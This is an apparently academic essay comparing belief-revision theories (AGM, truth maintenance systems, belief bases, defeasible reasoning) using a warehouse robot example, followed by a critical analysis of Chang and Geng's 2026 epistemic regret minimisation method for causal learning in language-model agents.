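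A program can also remove a conclusion by deleting the justification behind it. Doyle's original system had no direct way to do this, but Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, adds one. Suppose the robot learns that its record of falls came from another warehouse, and deletes the justification for Falls. The system finds that Falls relied on that justification, so it marks Falls and everything that depended on it as undecided, and looks for other valid justifications. It finds none, so Falls, Rule and Prediction all go out. Colour stays in because it never depended on Falls. If the robot had also recorded a manufacturer's warning about slippery red paint as a reason for Rule, Rule and Prediction would stay in too.

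Contradictions require a further procedure, *dependency-directed backtracking*. The system doesn't represent what its nodes mean, so the larger program must specify which combinations are contradictory. Suppose the robot has no information about the lorries, loads shelf 12 and finds that the package stays up. The backtracker traces the failed prediction to the only assumption behind it, Rule, and retracts Rule by supplying a justification for Other cause, the node on Rule's outlist. It also records that Rule led to a contradiction, so that the program does not repeat the mistake.

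The backtracker never retracts a premise. If a designer had entered the rule as a premise and the camera's reading as an assumption, the robot would have kept the rule and concluded that its camera was wrong. If both were premises, the system would have left the contradiction in place. The designer's choice of assumptions therefore largely determines which beliefs the system can give up, as an entrenchment ordering would, and it can protect a false rule just as well.

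### Basic and derived beliefs

*Belief bases* record less than truth maintenance systems but more than belief sets. A belief base is a set of sentences that need not contain all its consequences. Its members are the beliefs the agent holds independently, and everything else that follows from them is derived. The agent revises the base, and a derived belief disappears once the base no longer implies it.

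Two bases can have the same consequences and still change differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people's beliefs about a vote in parliament, and a similar case can arise in the warehouse. One robot saw that shelf 12 was red and saw its package on the floor, so its base is {r, f}. Another saw only the colour and applied its rule, so its base is {r, r → f}. Both bases have the same consequences, so the robots have the same belief set. A worker then tells both robots that the shelf is not red.

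| | Robot that saw the package | Robot that inferred the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Base before | r, f | r, r → f |
| Base after learning ¬r | ¬r, f | ¬r, r → f |
| Does it believe that the package fell? | Yes | It has no view |

AGM can reproduce this difference by giving the two robots different entrenchment orderings. Contraction on belief bases also avoids the disputed recovery postulate.

Belief bases, however, track only deductive support, so they do not solve the robot's problem. A few falls from red shelves do not logically imply that every red shelf drops its packages. The rule must therefore be in the base as an independent belief, and it can stay there after the robot gives up the reports of the falls. To connect the rule to its evidence, the robot needs a way to represent reasons that support a conclusion without guaranteeing it.

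### Pollock's objection

In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, Pollock and Gillies argue that an agent's beliefs and their logical relations alone don't determine how the agent should revise those beliefs. The right revision also depends on the agent's arguments, which start from perception and mostly use *defeasible* reasons, meaning reasons that further information can defeat.

A defeasible reason can fail in two ways. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports it. For example, an object's looking red is a reason to believe that it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it undercuts this reason, but is no evidence that the object is some other colour, since red things look red in red light too. The lorries at the dock likewise undercut the robot's rule, because they show that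 falls beside the dock are poor evidence about colour, though not that red shelves are safe.

More specific information can also undercut a statistical inference. In Pollock and Gillies' example, 95 per cent of people with spotted fingers have a certain disease, but only 5 per cent of those with spotted fingers and no fever have it. Someone who learns that Boris has spotted fingers and no fever should rely on the second figure. Similarly, the robot should judge a red shelf far from the dock by the record of distant red shelves, not of all red shelves.

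Even arguments that fail to produce a belief can matter later. Suppose Jones says that Smith is a liar, Smith says that Jones is a liar, and the listener trusts them equally. The listener should believe neither accusation. If Smith then says that it is raining, the listener should not believe that either, because Jones's unresolved accusation still gives the listener reason to doubt Smith. A list of the listener's beliefs would leave that accusation out. Pollock and Gillies therefore represent the agent's state as a graph of all its arguments and how they defeat each other. A revision adds an argument to the graph, and the agent then works out which conclusions remain undefeated.

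They conclude that nearly all the AGM postulates are false. For example, the success postulate fails when someone sees pink elephants but knows they are hallucinating. A defender can reply that AGM's input is a sentence the agent has already decided to accept, so the hallucination is not an input. This is a fair defense of success but not of vacuity, because a report the agent fully accepts can still undercut a belief.

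### Revision as a choice between belief states

Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, criticises AGM by treating revision as an economic choice. A rational agent compares the belief states it could adopt and picks one that it prefers at least as much as any other. Several may be equally good, so rational revision need not have the unique result that AGM requires. The agent may also prefer to hold fewer beliefs, whereas AGM assumes that keeping more is always better. Doyle calls this assumption generally plausible but sometimes doubtful.

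In practice, the preferences come from separate guidelines, such as trusting recent reports, specific rules or authoritative sources. Each guideline ranks only some beliefs, and they can conflict. One might favour the belief that Quakers are pacifists and another the belief that Republicans are not, so the agent cannot decide whether Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. Combining such guidelines is like combining voters' preferences. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, and Doyle adapts related results to show that no general method of combining partial preferences about beliefs can satisfy all of his rationality conditions.

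The economic view makes the standard behind a revision explicit, but does not ensure that the standard is good. If the robot ranked belief states only by how many packages they saved, it would have no reason to prefer the truth about the dock to its theory about colour. It would need a separate preference for well-supported beliefs, and therefore some record of their support.

### A logic that names its reasons

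In *Revisable Justified Belief*, Baltag, Renne and Smets (2015) add a record of reasons to a version of AGM. They write t :ᵖ q to mean that after the agent revises by p, t is a reason for its belief in q. When the agent draws an inference, it combines reasons. If t supports "if shelf 12 is red, its package fell" and u supports "shelf 12 is red", then t · u supports "its package fell", and the notation shows which reasons the agent combined. Another operation, +, pools reasons, so t + u supports whatever either t or u supports. A *certificate* stands for the best available reason for a sentence, so an agent can remember that it had an argument without remembering the details.

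The logic explains how a belief arises from a revision, but it does not change which beliefs the revision produces. Its theorems correspond exactly to those of the logic without reasons, including the principle behind vacuity. The robot therefore still keeps its rule when it hears about the lorries, though the rule now has a reason attached. Doyle's system gives up the rule because it uses its records to decide what to believe.

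### The defence of coherence

Gärdenfors defended the coherence view in a 1990 paper, and much of Doyle's 1992 article is a reply. One of Gärdenfors's arguments draws on psychological experiments, which have found that people rarely remember why they believe something and often keep a belief after learning that the original evidence for it was worthless. Doyle accepts the findings but denies that they count against a theory of how to build useful reasoning systems, which need not share human weaknesses.

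Gärdenfors also argued that keeping track of the sources of beliefs is "intellectually extremely costly" and brings little benefit, because agents seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle answers that Gärdenfors never compared the effort this takes with the effort of revising without justifications. If no justification has an outlist, the time needed to update a truth maintenance system grows at most with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. With outlists it can grow exponentially, but so can the time needed to revise by an entrenchment ordering. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption Based TMS* adds that stored justifications can save work, describing them as a cache that spares a program from repeating inferences. Gärdenfors may be right that justifications seldom fail for most beliefs, but the justification for the robot's rule was never good.

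Gärdenfors's third argument is that an entrenchment ordering already contains the agent's reasons. If Oscar is wearing a hat only because it is raining, an agent who gives up the belief that it is raining should also give up the belief about the hat, and the ordering determines whether that happens. An earlier definition by Wolfgang Spohn generalizes this. In AGM's terms, p is a reason for q if the agent believes both and "p or q" is no more entrenched than p, so giving up p always means giving up q.

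The definition gives mixed results for the two robots that learned about shelf 12. Before the worker's report, both had inferred from the shelf's colour that its package fell. For the camera-first robot, r and "r or f" have entrenchment 2 and f has entrenchment 1, so the colour counts as a reason for the fall but not the reverse, which matches how the robot reasoned. For the rule-first robot, all three sentences have entrenchment 1, so each belief counts as a reason for the other. Gärdenfors acknowledged that the definition allows such circles and hoped for a better one.

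Doyle adds that the definition fails when a belief has two independent supports. If a camera and a worker each give the robot enough evidence that a package fell, the robot can stop trusting either one and still believe the package fell, so the definition counts neither as a reason. Doyle also suggests that the translation might work in the opposite direction, with a system computing its entrenchment ordering from stored reasons.

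In 1994 Alvaro del Val proved in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* that the two kinds of theory are mathematically equivalent. This weakens any claim that AGM cannot imitate an agent that tracks its reasons, but the two are still not equally convenient. When the robot draws an inference, it can store the new justification, whereas an entrenchment ordering would have to change in ways that, as Doyle points out, AGM never specifies.

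### Why a recorded justification can still be bad

A trainer who wants to penalise the robot's reasoning on a day when no package falls needs a representation that separates the rule from the inference behind it. A justification does this by identifying the faulty step, in which the robot generalised from falls beside the dock to all red shelves. A belief set does not separate the two, and a belief base shows only that the robot holds the rule independently.

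The recorded reasons must also be the ones the robot acts on. Doyle notes that a system can record reasons without using them. If the robot recorded one argument and acted on another, a penalty might improve the recorded argument without changing the robot's behaviour.

Even an accurate record can contain a bad argument. A truth maintenance system checks whether the nodes on a justification's lists are in or out, not whether they support its conclusion. In the example, the rule went out after the report about the lorries only because someone had listed "something other than colour explains the falls" as an exception and had connected lorries to it.

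A justification can also be too easy to satisfy. Doyle shows how to imitate a coherence theory by giving each belief, once adopted, a new justification that holds until something directly challenges the belief. The robot's rule would then survive the loss of all its original evidence.

Spurious success can supply another bad justification. After a year without losses, the robot might record "grey shelves kept their packages" as a reason for its rule. The premise is true, and the system would detect no circularity. The robot used grey shelves only because it already believed the rule, but a justification records only what a belief rests on, so it would omit this fact. Finding the fault requires a comparison with the dock theory or with a repainted shelf, and the record contains neither.

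## Epistemic regret minimisation: penalising a wrong model behind a right answer

A recorded justification shows what the robot's rule is based on, but not whether the rule correctly predicts what would happen to a repainted shelf. Chang's epistemic regret minimisation (the regret method) adds that prediction to the record and penalises the agent if the prediction is wrong, even when the task went well.

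Chang published the first version alone in February 2026 and had revised it with Longling Geng by May. The revision renames several ideas and adds a theorem.

### Three levels of causal question

The method builds on a hierarchy of causal questions that Judea Pearl set out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). In Pearl's notation, do(red) means that someone made the shelf red rather than found it red.

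| Level | Activity | Question in the warehouse | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | How often do packages fall from red shelves? | P(fall ∣ red) |
| Intervention | Doing | If a worker paints this shelf red, will its package fall? | P(fall ∣ do(red)) |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | The package on red shelf 12 fell. Would it have fallen if the shelf had been grey? | P(fall with grey ∣ red, fell) |

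*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives medical examples of the lower two levels. Association covers what a symptom reveals about a disease, and intervention covers whether taking aspirin will cure a headache.

Pearl puts counterfactuals at the top of his causal hierarchy because a model that can answer them can also answer questions about interventions and observations, but the reverse does not hold. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

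A *structural causal model* makes the difference between the levels precise. It consists of a causal graph and, for each variable, an equation that determines the variable's value from its direct causes and outside influences. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

Suppose half the shelves are red and stand by the dock, and the other half are grey and stand at the quiet end, with fall rates of 0.7 and 0.1 as before. Then P(fall | red) is 0.7. If a worker picks a shelf at random from the whole warehouse and paints it red, the probability of a fall is the average of the two rates, 0.4.

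Chang relies here on a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that observational data do not in general determine the effects of interventions.

### Rung collapse and entrenchment

*Rung collapse* is Chang's term for answering a question with reasoning from a lower level of the hierarchy. Under the February definition, it occurs only if the shortcut gives a different answer from the correct method. The robot makes this mistake when it is asked about painting a distant shelf red and answers 0.7, the rate it has observed for red shelves, instead of 0.1. In the February version, Chang finds the same mistake in image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them. These classifiers rely on the correlation between grass and cows, although adding grass to a photograph would not put a cow in it.

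The February version also asserts that a language model trained to predict text cannot reliably work out the effects of interventions when its training text does not describe the causal structure involved. The May version argues for this by comparing a world where X causes Y with one where a third variable causes both and X has no effect on Y. If both worlds produce the same observations, they also produce the same prediction errors during training, so training cannot push the model towards the correct causal structure.

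The May version also argues that training on outcome reward reinforces sound causal reasoning and reliance on a correlation equally when both lead a model to the same correct answer. This is because the reward depends only on the answer.

Chang concludes that outcome reward entrenches wrong causal models. The argument about equal rewards supports only part of this conclusion, because it shows that reward gives neither sound nor faulty reasoning an advantage. An agent that starts out using the faulty reasoning more often could still come to rely on it, since it would collect more of its rewards that way.

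### The causal graph and the log

In both versions, the agent is a language model whose weights stay fixed. It learns by changing external records that people can inspect.

The main record is a causal graph in which each arrow has a weight for the agent's confidence in it. The agent's belief set is the set of arrows whose weights exceed a threshold, θ_min. The arrows must never form a loop, so the graph cannot show falls causing dock traffic if it already shows dock traffic causing falls. The agent adds the graph to the language model's prompt for each new task.

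The other record is the *causal transaction log*, which stores the agent's predictions alongside what happened. An entry for the robot might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 09:00 |
| State | Shelf 30 is grey and stands at the quiet end |
| Causal hypothesis | Red shelves make packages fall |
| Action | Have shelf 30 painted red, then load it |
| Predicted outcome | A fall, with probability 0.7 |
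| Observed outcome | No fall |
| Error | 0.7 |

This entry links the rule to a test it could fail, whereas a justification in Doyle's system would link it to the falls that first suggested it.

### The three-part loss

The method scores the agent with a loss, a number that the agent tries to make as small as possible:

L = L_task + λR_ep + μL_con

L_task measures failure at the task, such as lost packages. R_ep is the epistemic regret, and L_con penalises inconsistency in the graph, which here means loops. The numbers λ and μ set how heavily epistemic regret and inconsistency count. In the February version, Chang writes the loss as a function of the language model's weights, although those never change. In the May version, the loss is a function of the graph.

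Epistemic regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted distribution of outcomes under an intervention, P̂, and the actual one, P:

R_ep = Σ P̂(y) ln[P̂(y) / P(y)]

The sum runs over all possible outcomes y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the prediction gets worse. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

For a shelf painted red at the quiet end, the robot predicts a fall with probability 0.7, and the true probability is 0.1:

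R_ep = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) ≈ 1.36 − 0.33 = 1.03 nats

Suppose the package stays up, λ is 1 and the graph has no loops. A loss based only on the task would be 0, but the regret method's loss is 1.03.

The size of the penalty depends on which experiment the robot runs:

| Intervention | Predicted fall rate | True fall rate | Regret in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint a grey shelf at the quiet end red | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.03 |
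| Paint a shelf chosen at random red | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Repaint a red dockside shelf in the same red | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Paint a red dockside shelf grey | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.79 |

The two versions define the actual distribution differently. In February, Chang compares the prediction with the observed results of the agent's interventions. In May, Chang and Geng compare it with the distribution implied by the true causal graph, which the agent does not know and must estimate from those results. Early on, this estimate can make the regret infinite, because the formula divides by zero if the robot predicts some falls but has not yet observed any. After ten trials at the quiet end, the chance of this is about 35 per cent, so a practical version would need to adjust the early estimates.

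### The revision algorithm

The loss specifies what the agent should minimise, and a separate algorithm changes the graph. In the May version, the agent breaks its goal into subtasks. For each one, it states a causal hypothesis, predicts an outcome, acts and logs the result. If the prediction error exceeds a set tolerance, it revises the graph as follows:

1. Extract the causal claims from the hypothesis. Each claim is an arrow, such as "red → fall".
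2. For each claim, look up in the log how much evidence supports it, s, and how much refutes it, r.
3. Calculate the agent's confidence in the claim as s / (s + r + ε), where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero.
4. If the confidence is below θ_min, remove the arrow. Chang and Geng label this step AGM contraction.
5. If the confidence is above a higher threshold, θ_max, increase the arrow's weight.
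6. If the confidence lies between the thresholds, leave the arrow as it is.
7. After checking every claim, make sure that the graph has no loops, and return it.

Suppose θ_min is 0.3 and θ_max is 0.8. Workers paint ten shelves at the quiet end red, the robot loads them all, and one package falls. If each fall supports "red → fall" and each package that stays up refutes it, then s is 1 and r is 9. The robot's confidence is about 0.1, so it removes the arrow.

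The result depends on which entries count as evidence. If the robot instead counted ten ordinary days of loading red shelves beside the dock, with seven falls, its confidence would be about 0.7 and the arrow would stay. Chang argues that confounded observations cannot distort the method's results, because its inputs come from interventions. The robot must therefore log tests of colour separately from its routine work.

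The tolerance also matters, because the prediction is a probability, while a package either falls or stays up. With a tolerance of 0.5, a robot that predicts a fall with probability 0.7 revises its graph if the package stays up, because the error is 0.7, but not if the package falls, because the error is 0.3. Like an AGM agent, it does not change its beliefs after an outcome it expected. But the entry stays in the log and can affect the counts in a later revision.

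When the agent's reasoning is a passage of text, a program converts it into arrows. The May version then counts the arrows that appear in both the reasoning and the graph supported by the log, and divides that count by the total number of distinct arrows in the two. Suppose the log supports "dock → colour" and "dock → fall", and the robot's reasoning contains "dock → fall" and "red → fall". They share one of three distinct arrows, so the score is one third.

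### When an action counts as an intervention

The method needs data from interventions, and both versions argue that an agent can produce them by acting. Their *physical grounding theorem* states that an action which sets X to x has the same effect on other variables as do(X = x), under two assumptions:

- *Independent mechanisms*: changing how one variable gets its value does not change the equations for the others.
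- *Actuator independence*: the agent's control signal alone determines the value of X, whatever X's usual causes are doing. The May version calls this *intervention independence*.

The proof follows from the definition of an intervention. In the mathematical model, do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the value x and leaves the other equations in place. Under actuator independence, the physical action also overrides whatever normally determines X, and under the assumption of independent mechanisms, everything else works as before. The action and the mathematical operation therefore produce the same distribution of outcomes.

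A worker who repaints shelves chosen by lottery could satisfy both assumptions. If the worker repainted only shelves that had recently dropped packages, dock activity would influence which shelves became red and again confound the comparison. If the worker's ladder loosened the shelves, painting would affect falls through something other than colour. Chang holds that direct physical manipulation, database writes, running code and calls to other software all satisfy actuator independence.

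The February version adds a corollary that, after an intervention on colour, the probability of a fall no longer depends on the dock. This is wrong as written, because lorries would still shake a repainted shelf. The intervention removes the link between the dock and the shelf's colour, but not the one between the dock and falls.

### The result on preventing entrenchment

Chang's main claim is that an agent using this loss cannot settle on a wrong causal model through spurious success. The result is a theorem in the February version and a lemma in the May version. It treats two graphs as *interventionally equivalent* if they predict the same results for every intervention. The May version gives this proof:

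1. Suppose the agent has a task loss of zero, but its graph is not interventionally equivalent to the true one.
2. There is then some intervention for which the two graphs predict different distributions of outcomes.
3. By the physical grounding theorem, the agent's interventions produce outcomes from the true distribution, so its epistemic regret is greater than zero.
4. The total loss is at least λ times the regret, so it is also greater than zero.
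5. The loss therefore has a non-zero gradient, meaning that some small change to the graph would reduce it, and this pushes the agent towards the true graph.

In the warehouse, the robot's graph has an arrow from colour to falls and the true graph does not. The two graphs predict different results for painting a distant shelf red, so this intervention adds 1.03λ to the robot's regret even if no package falls. The guarantee depends on the robot carrying out such an intervention at some point, and on step 5's assumption that a positive loss implies a non-zero gradient.

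### Recovering the true distribution

Another theorem in both versions is that the agent's estimate of P(Y | do(X)) converges to the true distribution as the number of interventions grows without limit. The theorem requires actuator independence and independent mechanisms, and also that the agent can always observe Y and that the world is *stationary*, meaning the probabilities do not change over time.

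Under these conditions, each repetition of an intervention is an independent draw from the same distribution. The strong law of large numbers then guarantees that the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities. The agent must try each value of X infinitely often, which Chang and Geng say the method's exploration ensures.

The May version also bounds the error after a finite number of trials. If Y has k possible values and the agent sets X to x in N trials, the probability that any estimated frequency is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2Nε²). To keep that probability no greater than δ, the agent needs

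N ≥ [1 / (2ε²)] ln(2k/δ)

For the shelves, k is 2, because a package either falls or stays up. An error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence requires N ≥ 50 × ln 80 ≈ 219.1, so at least 220 interventions are needed. Halving the permitted error to 0.05 raises the number to 877.

The bound is conservative because it counts errors in the rate of falls and the rate of packages staying up separately, although the two rates always add up to 1. Counting the error only once reduces the number of trials from 220 to 185. The robot also needs much less precision to reject its theory. An error below 0.3 is enough to distinguish a fall rate of 0.1 from one of 0.7, which takes only 25 trials by the original formula.

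These figures cover only the distribution of falls for one colour. Chang and Geng note that recovering the whole causal graph also requires interventions on enough of its variables and *faithfulness*, which rules out cases where separate causal effects cancel exactly and hide a connection. They acknowledge that their experiments across repeated episodes violate stationarity, because the agent changes its strategy as it learns, so they treat the guarantee as a best case.

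### Separation from outcome-only learning

The May version adds a *separation theorem* to show that the regret method can learn something that outcome-only learning cannot. The theorem is about RLER, an extension of the method that carries evidence from one episode to the next. It applies to a case like the warehouse, where a hidden variable C causes both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y.

An outcome-only learner sees pairs of values for X and Y. These pairs fit a graph with an arrow from X to Y as well as they fit the true graph. As with the colour and dock theories, the learner's rewards give it no basis for rejecting the false graph.

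RLER also has a log of interventions. When the agent sets X itself, Y does not respond, so any hypothesis with an arrow from X to Y makes wrong predictions. When several such errors involve the same part of the graph, the agent starts a discovery procedure:

1. It finds the arrows that the failed hypotheses have in common, such as "red → fall".
2. The language model proposes a new variable that might explain the errors, such as traffic at the dock.
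3. The agent checks that the variable explains the original correlation, fits the logged interventions and is not already implied by the graph.
4. If the variable passes, the agent adds it to the graph. Chang and Geng describe this step as AGM expansion.

The convergence proof relies on known results about fast causal inference, an algorithm that works out as much of a causal graph as the data allow when some common causes are hidden. The theorem guarantees only a graph that makes the right predictions about interventions, so the agent may misidentify the hidden variable. It could call the cause "traffic" when the real cause is a loose floor panel, and still reject the arrow from colour to falls.

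*Trivium*, Chang's June 2026 follow-up, gives a version of this result with rates. When two causal models produce identical observations, the time an outcome-only learner spends with the wrong one grows, in the worst case, at least linearly with the number of steps. A learner that can run experiments needs a number of tests that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, though it needs more if outcomes are noisy or the causal effect is small.

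### Reasoning guards and routing

Both versions add two layers to the revision of the graph. The first detects mistakes that recur in unrelated subjects, such as ignoring common causes in both medicine and finance. When a type of mistake becomes frequent enough, the agent adds a *reasoning guard*, a general instruction included in all its later prompts. The guard against overlooked confounders is an instruction to list possible common causes of X and Y, and the guard against premature certainty is an instruction to look for alternatives when the model's confidence exceeds 0.9. If a guard increases epistemic regret, the agent removes it. When regret on a kind of task stays high despite these corrections, the second layer sends such tasks to a different model or a human reviewer.

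### Changes between versions

Chang and Geng kept the central idea but changed much of the vocabulary.

| Idea | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A correct outcome from a wrong causal model | Aleatoric success | Spurious success |
| Outcome reward strengthening that model | Aleatoric entrenchment | Reward entrenchment |
| An action that sets a variable regardless of its usual causes | Actuator independence | Intervention independence |
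| Preventing entrenchment | Theorem 2 | Lemma 1 |
| Recovering the true distribution | Theorem 3 | Theorem 2 |
| Separation from outcome-only learning | Not included | Theorem 3 |
| Real cause of the falls in the shelf example | Activity at a loading dock | Floor vibration near a conveyor belt |

In February, Chang described the method as a revision operator that satisfies the AGM postulates. The May version proves four properties of contraction and leaves a full proof of equivalence with AGM to future work.

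The word "regret" has also caused confusion. In research on learning from rewards, it usually means the gap between the reward an agent earned and what it could have earned by acting optimally. An agent can have no regret in that sense and still have a badly wrong causal model. In a corrected version of *Trivium*, Chang acknowledges the confusion and plans to use "liability" or "debt" in later work.

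*Trivium* also redefines epistemic regret as −ln P(G*), where P(G*) is the probability the agent gives to the true causal graph. An agent in use does not know which graph is true, so the program Chang ran instead calculates −ln P(Ĝ), where Ĝ is the graph the agent has adopted. Suppose the robot has adopted the colour theory with a probability of 0.8 and gives the dock theory, which is true, 0.2. Its epistemic regret is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61 nats, but the substitute is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If the robot became more confident in the colour theory, its true regret would rise while the substitute fell.

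## Does the regret method satisfy AGM and prevent entrenchment?

Chang makes the formal claims that the regret method is a form of AGM revision and that it stops an agent from settling on a false causal model through spurious success. The first claim bears on the second because an AGM agent that accepts a report contradicting one of its beliefs must give up that belief at once, however often acting on it has succeeded. If the regret method satisfied the AGM postulates, the robot would abandon its theory about red shelves after accepting a single report that contradicted it.

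In February, Chang wrote that the method inherits success, inclusion, vacuity and consistency from AGM, but proved none of them. The May version contains a proof, but it covers only contraction and changes the meaning of two postulates. Neither version goes through the postulates for revision one by one, so the verdicts on them given here, and the worked examples, are not Chang's.

### What the May version proves

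Chang and Geng define the belief set as the arrows whose weights exceed θ_min. They assume that the graph never contains a loop, that the procedure for repairing loops does nothing else, that contraction adds no arrows, and that removing one arrow leaves all other arrows and weights unchanged. They derive five properties from this definition and these assumptions.

| Property | In AGM | In the May version |
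|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains all its logical consequences. | The result is a graph without loops. |
| Inclusion | The agent gains no beliefs. | The agent gains no arrows. |
| Vacuity | Giving up what one does not believe changes nothing. | Removing an arrow that is not in the belief set changes nothing. |
| Success | The agent no longer believes p, unless p is a logical truth. | The arrow is gone, if the agent carries out the contraction. |
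| Recovery | Adding p back restores every lost belief. | Putting the arrow back restores the old set, if new evidence supports it and no loop results. |

Inclusion and vacuity follow almost immediately from the assumptions. Closure, however, is no longer the same property as in AGM. Under AGM, an agent that accepts "dock → fall" must also accept "dock → fall or red → fall", but the graph cannot represent a sentence containing "or".

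Treating the arrows as a belief base would solve this problem, because a base need not contain its consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four postulates characterise partial meet contraction on belief bases: success, inclusion, relevance and uniformity. *Relevance* requires that the agent drop a belief only if it helped to imply the sentence being given up, and *uniformity* requires that two sentences implied by exactly the same parts of the base get the same treatment. Removing a single arrow meets all four, because no arrow follows logically from the others, but so would removing an item from any list of logically independent items. The hard cases for theories of contraction involve compound sentences, such as "Cleopatra had a son or a daughter", and the regret method never contracts by such a sentence.

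A missing arrow is harder to reconcile with AGM. In AGM, an agent that gives up a belief becomes undecided about it. In the possible-worlds picture, contraction adds worlds to those the agent considers possible. But a causal graph with no arrow from colour to falls predicts that repainting a shelf will make no difference, so a robot that removes the arrow goes from believing that colour matters to believing that it doesn't. Chang and Geng could instead treat a missing arrow as leaving the question open, but then the graph would not predict what repainting does, and the robot could not calculate its regret.

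### The postulates for revision

To get from contraction to revision, Chang and Geng say that their algorithm "mirrors" the Levi identity, in that the agent first removes arrows that conflict with an observation and then strengthens those that the observation supports. The algorithm's results on the postulates for revision are as follows.

| Postulate | Does the regret method satisfy it? |
|---|---|
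| Closure | Only if one adds the logical consequences of the arrows. |
| Success | No. The log records every result, but the graph changes only when enough results have accumulated. |
| Inclusion | Not when the agent invents a variable such as dock traffic, which follows from neither its old graph nor the result. |
| Vacuity | No. Several results that are each compatible with an arrow can together remove it. |
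| Consistency | Only in the sense that the graph has no loops. The graph can still conflict with the log. |
| Extensionality | Only if the program that turns text into arrows finds the same arrows whatever the wording. |
| Superexpansion and subexpansion | Not in general, because the order of the evidence can affect the result. |

Success matters most here, because AGM's guarantee of correction depends on it. Suppose the log has eight results in favour of "red → fall" and none against, and θ_min is 0.3, as in the earlier example. Chang gives no values for the thresholds. One result against the arrow lowers the robot's confidence to 8/9, so the robot keeps the arrow and removes it only after the 19th such result.

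This caution is reasonable. One package in ten falls even at the quiet end, so a single result is weak evidence about colour either way. Friedman and Halpern made the same point with the example of a scientist on the tower of Pisa, who should not drop a theory after one trial. Failing vacuity is also an advantage, because evidence can undermine a belief without contradicting it, as Goodman and Salow's examples showed. The regret method can respond to such evidence, unlike AGM. Inventing a variable is useful too, since AGM cannot supply a concept that the agent's language lacks.

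The effect of the order of results is harder to defend. Suppose the log has one result for the arrow and two against, so the robot's confidence is 0.33 and the arrow is in the graph. Three more results arrive, one against and two for. If the one against comes first, confidence drops to 0.25 and the robot removes the arrow. The other two raise confidence to 0.5, but that lies between the thresholds, so the arrow stays out. If the two for the arrow come first, confidence rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.5, and the arrow stays in. The robot ends up with different graphs from the same results. In AGM, the order of reports makes no difference as long as each is compatible with what the agent believes when it arrives.

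### Weights and loops

AGM revision changes only the belief set. Raising an arrow's weight from 0.85 to 0.9 leaves that set unchanged, so strengthening an arrow is not an AGM operation. The closest counterpart is the change in the ordering during iterated revision, which has its own postulates.

The weights don't work like an entrenchment ordering either, because the regret method compares each arrow's record with a fixed number, not with other arrows' records. If a failed prediction rested on two arrows, the robot may remove both or neither, even when removing one would have been enough. The May proof assumes that contraction affects one arrow at a time, so it covers each removal but not the whole revision.

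Repairing loops can also remove more than necessary. Adding an arrow can create a loop that needs repair, though this doesn't happen in the May proof, where an arrow is removed. Suppose the robot believes that falls lead to inspections and that inspections lead workers to move shelves. It then gets good evidence that moving shelves causes falls. The three arrows now form a loop, which the repair procedure must break. If it deletes the new arrow, the robot has rejected its input. If it deletes the weaker of the two old arrows, it behaves much like AGM. If it deletes all three, it loses far more than necessary. Chang and Geng's assumptions allow any of these. All three arrows might also be true, since falls, inspections and moved shelves could affect one another over several weeks.

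The May version also appeals to AGM's representation theorem. But we can apply that theorem to an operation only after showing that the operation satisfies the postulates, so the theorem cannot replace the missing proof.

Chang could fairly reply that no large system follows AGM exactly. Almeida and Casals report that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in the worst case, which makes exact revision infeasible at scale, and that approximations may lose its theoretical guarantees. The regret method takes little computation by comparison because it needs only two counts for each arrow. It is acceptable to call such a method "AGM-style", but the label does not show that the method drops a contradicted belief at once, as AGM guarantees, so the claim about entrenchment needs separate support.

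### How successes accumulate behind a false arrow

A correct prediction leaves the graph alone, but in the log it counts as support for every causal claim behind the prediction.

In February, Chang wrote that after a spurious success the agent's prediction still diverges from the outcome, so its regret is positive. This doesn't follow from Chang's definition of spurious success, which requires only that the false graph give the correct outcome a nonzero probability. That probability can equal the true one. For example, on an ordinary day, the robot puts a package on a grey shelf at the quiet end and predicts a fall with probability 0.1. The true probability is also 0.1, so its regret is zero.

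Suppose the robot does this a hundred times, and ninety packages stay up. If each of these counts as a success for "red → fall", the log has ninety results for the arrow and ten against, so the robot's confidence is 0.9. This is above the θ_max of 0.8, so the robot can increase the arrow's weight. But the algorithm adjusts weights only during a revision, and a revision starts only after a failed prediction. The robot therefore strengthens its false arrow after a package falls from a grey shelf.

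Now suppose workers paint ten shelves at the quiet end red, and nine of the ten packages stay up. The robot should then reject the theory. But the log now has 91 results for the arrow and 19 against, so confidence is still 0.83, and the robot strengthens the arrow again. At this rate, confidence would take about 300 such trials to fall to 0.3.

Chang would answer that ordinary days don't belong in the count, because the robot does not intervene on colour on those days. This is a good answer in principle, but the algorithm has no step that excludes them. The pseudocode labels every action the agent executes as an intervention and logs the result.

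A strict filter would not be enough either, because a genuine intervention can still fail to test the theory. Suppose workers repaint dockside shelves in the same red, and the dock is now so busy that 95 in 100 packages fall. The painting satisfies all of Chang's conditions. A hundred trials give 95 results for the arrow and 5 against, although the dock theory predicts the same falls. The robot would then need 217 further results against the arrow, and none in its favour, to remove it.

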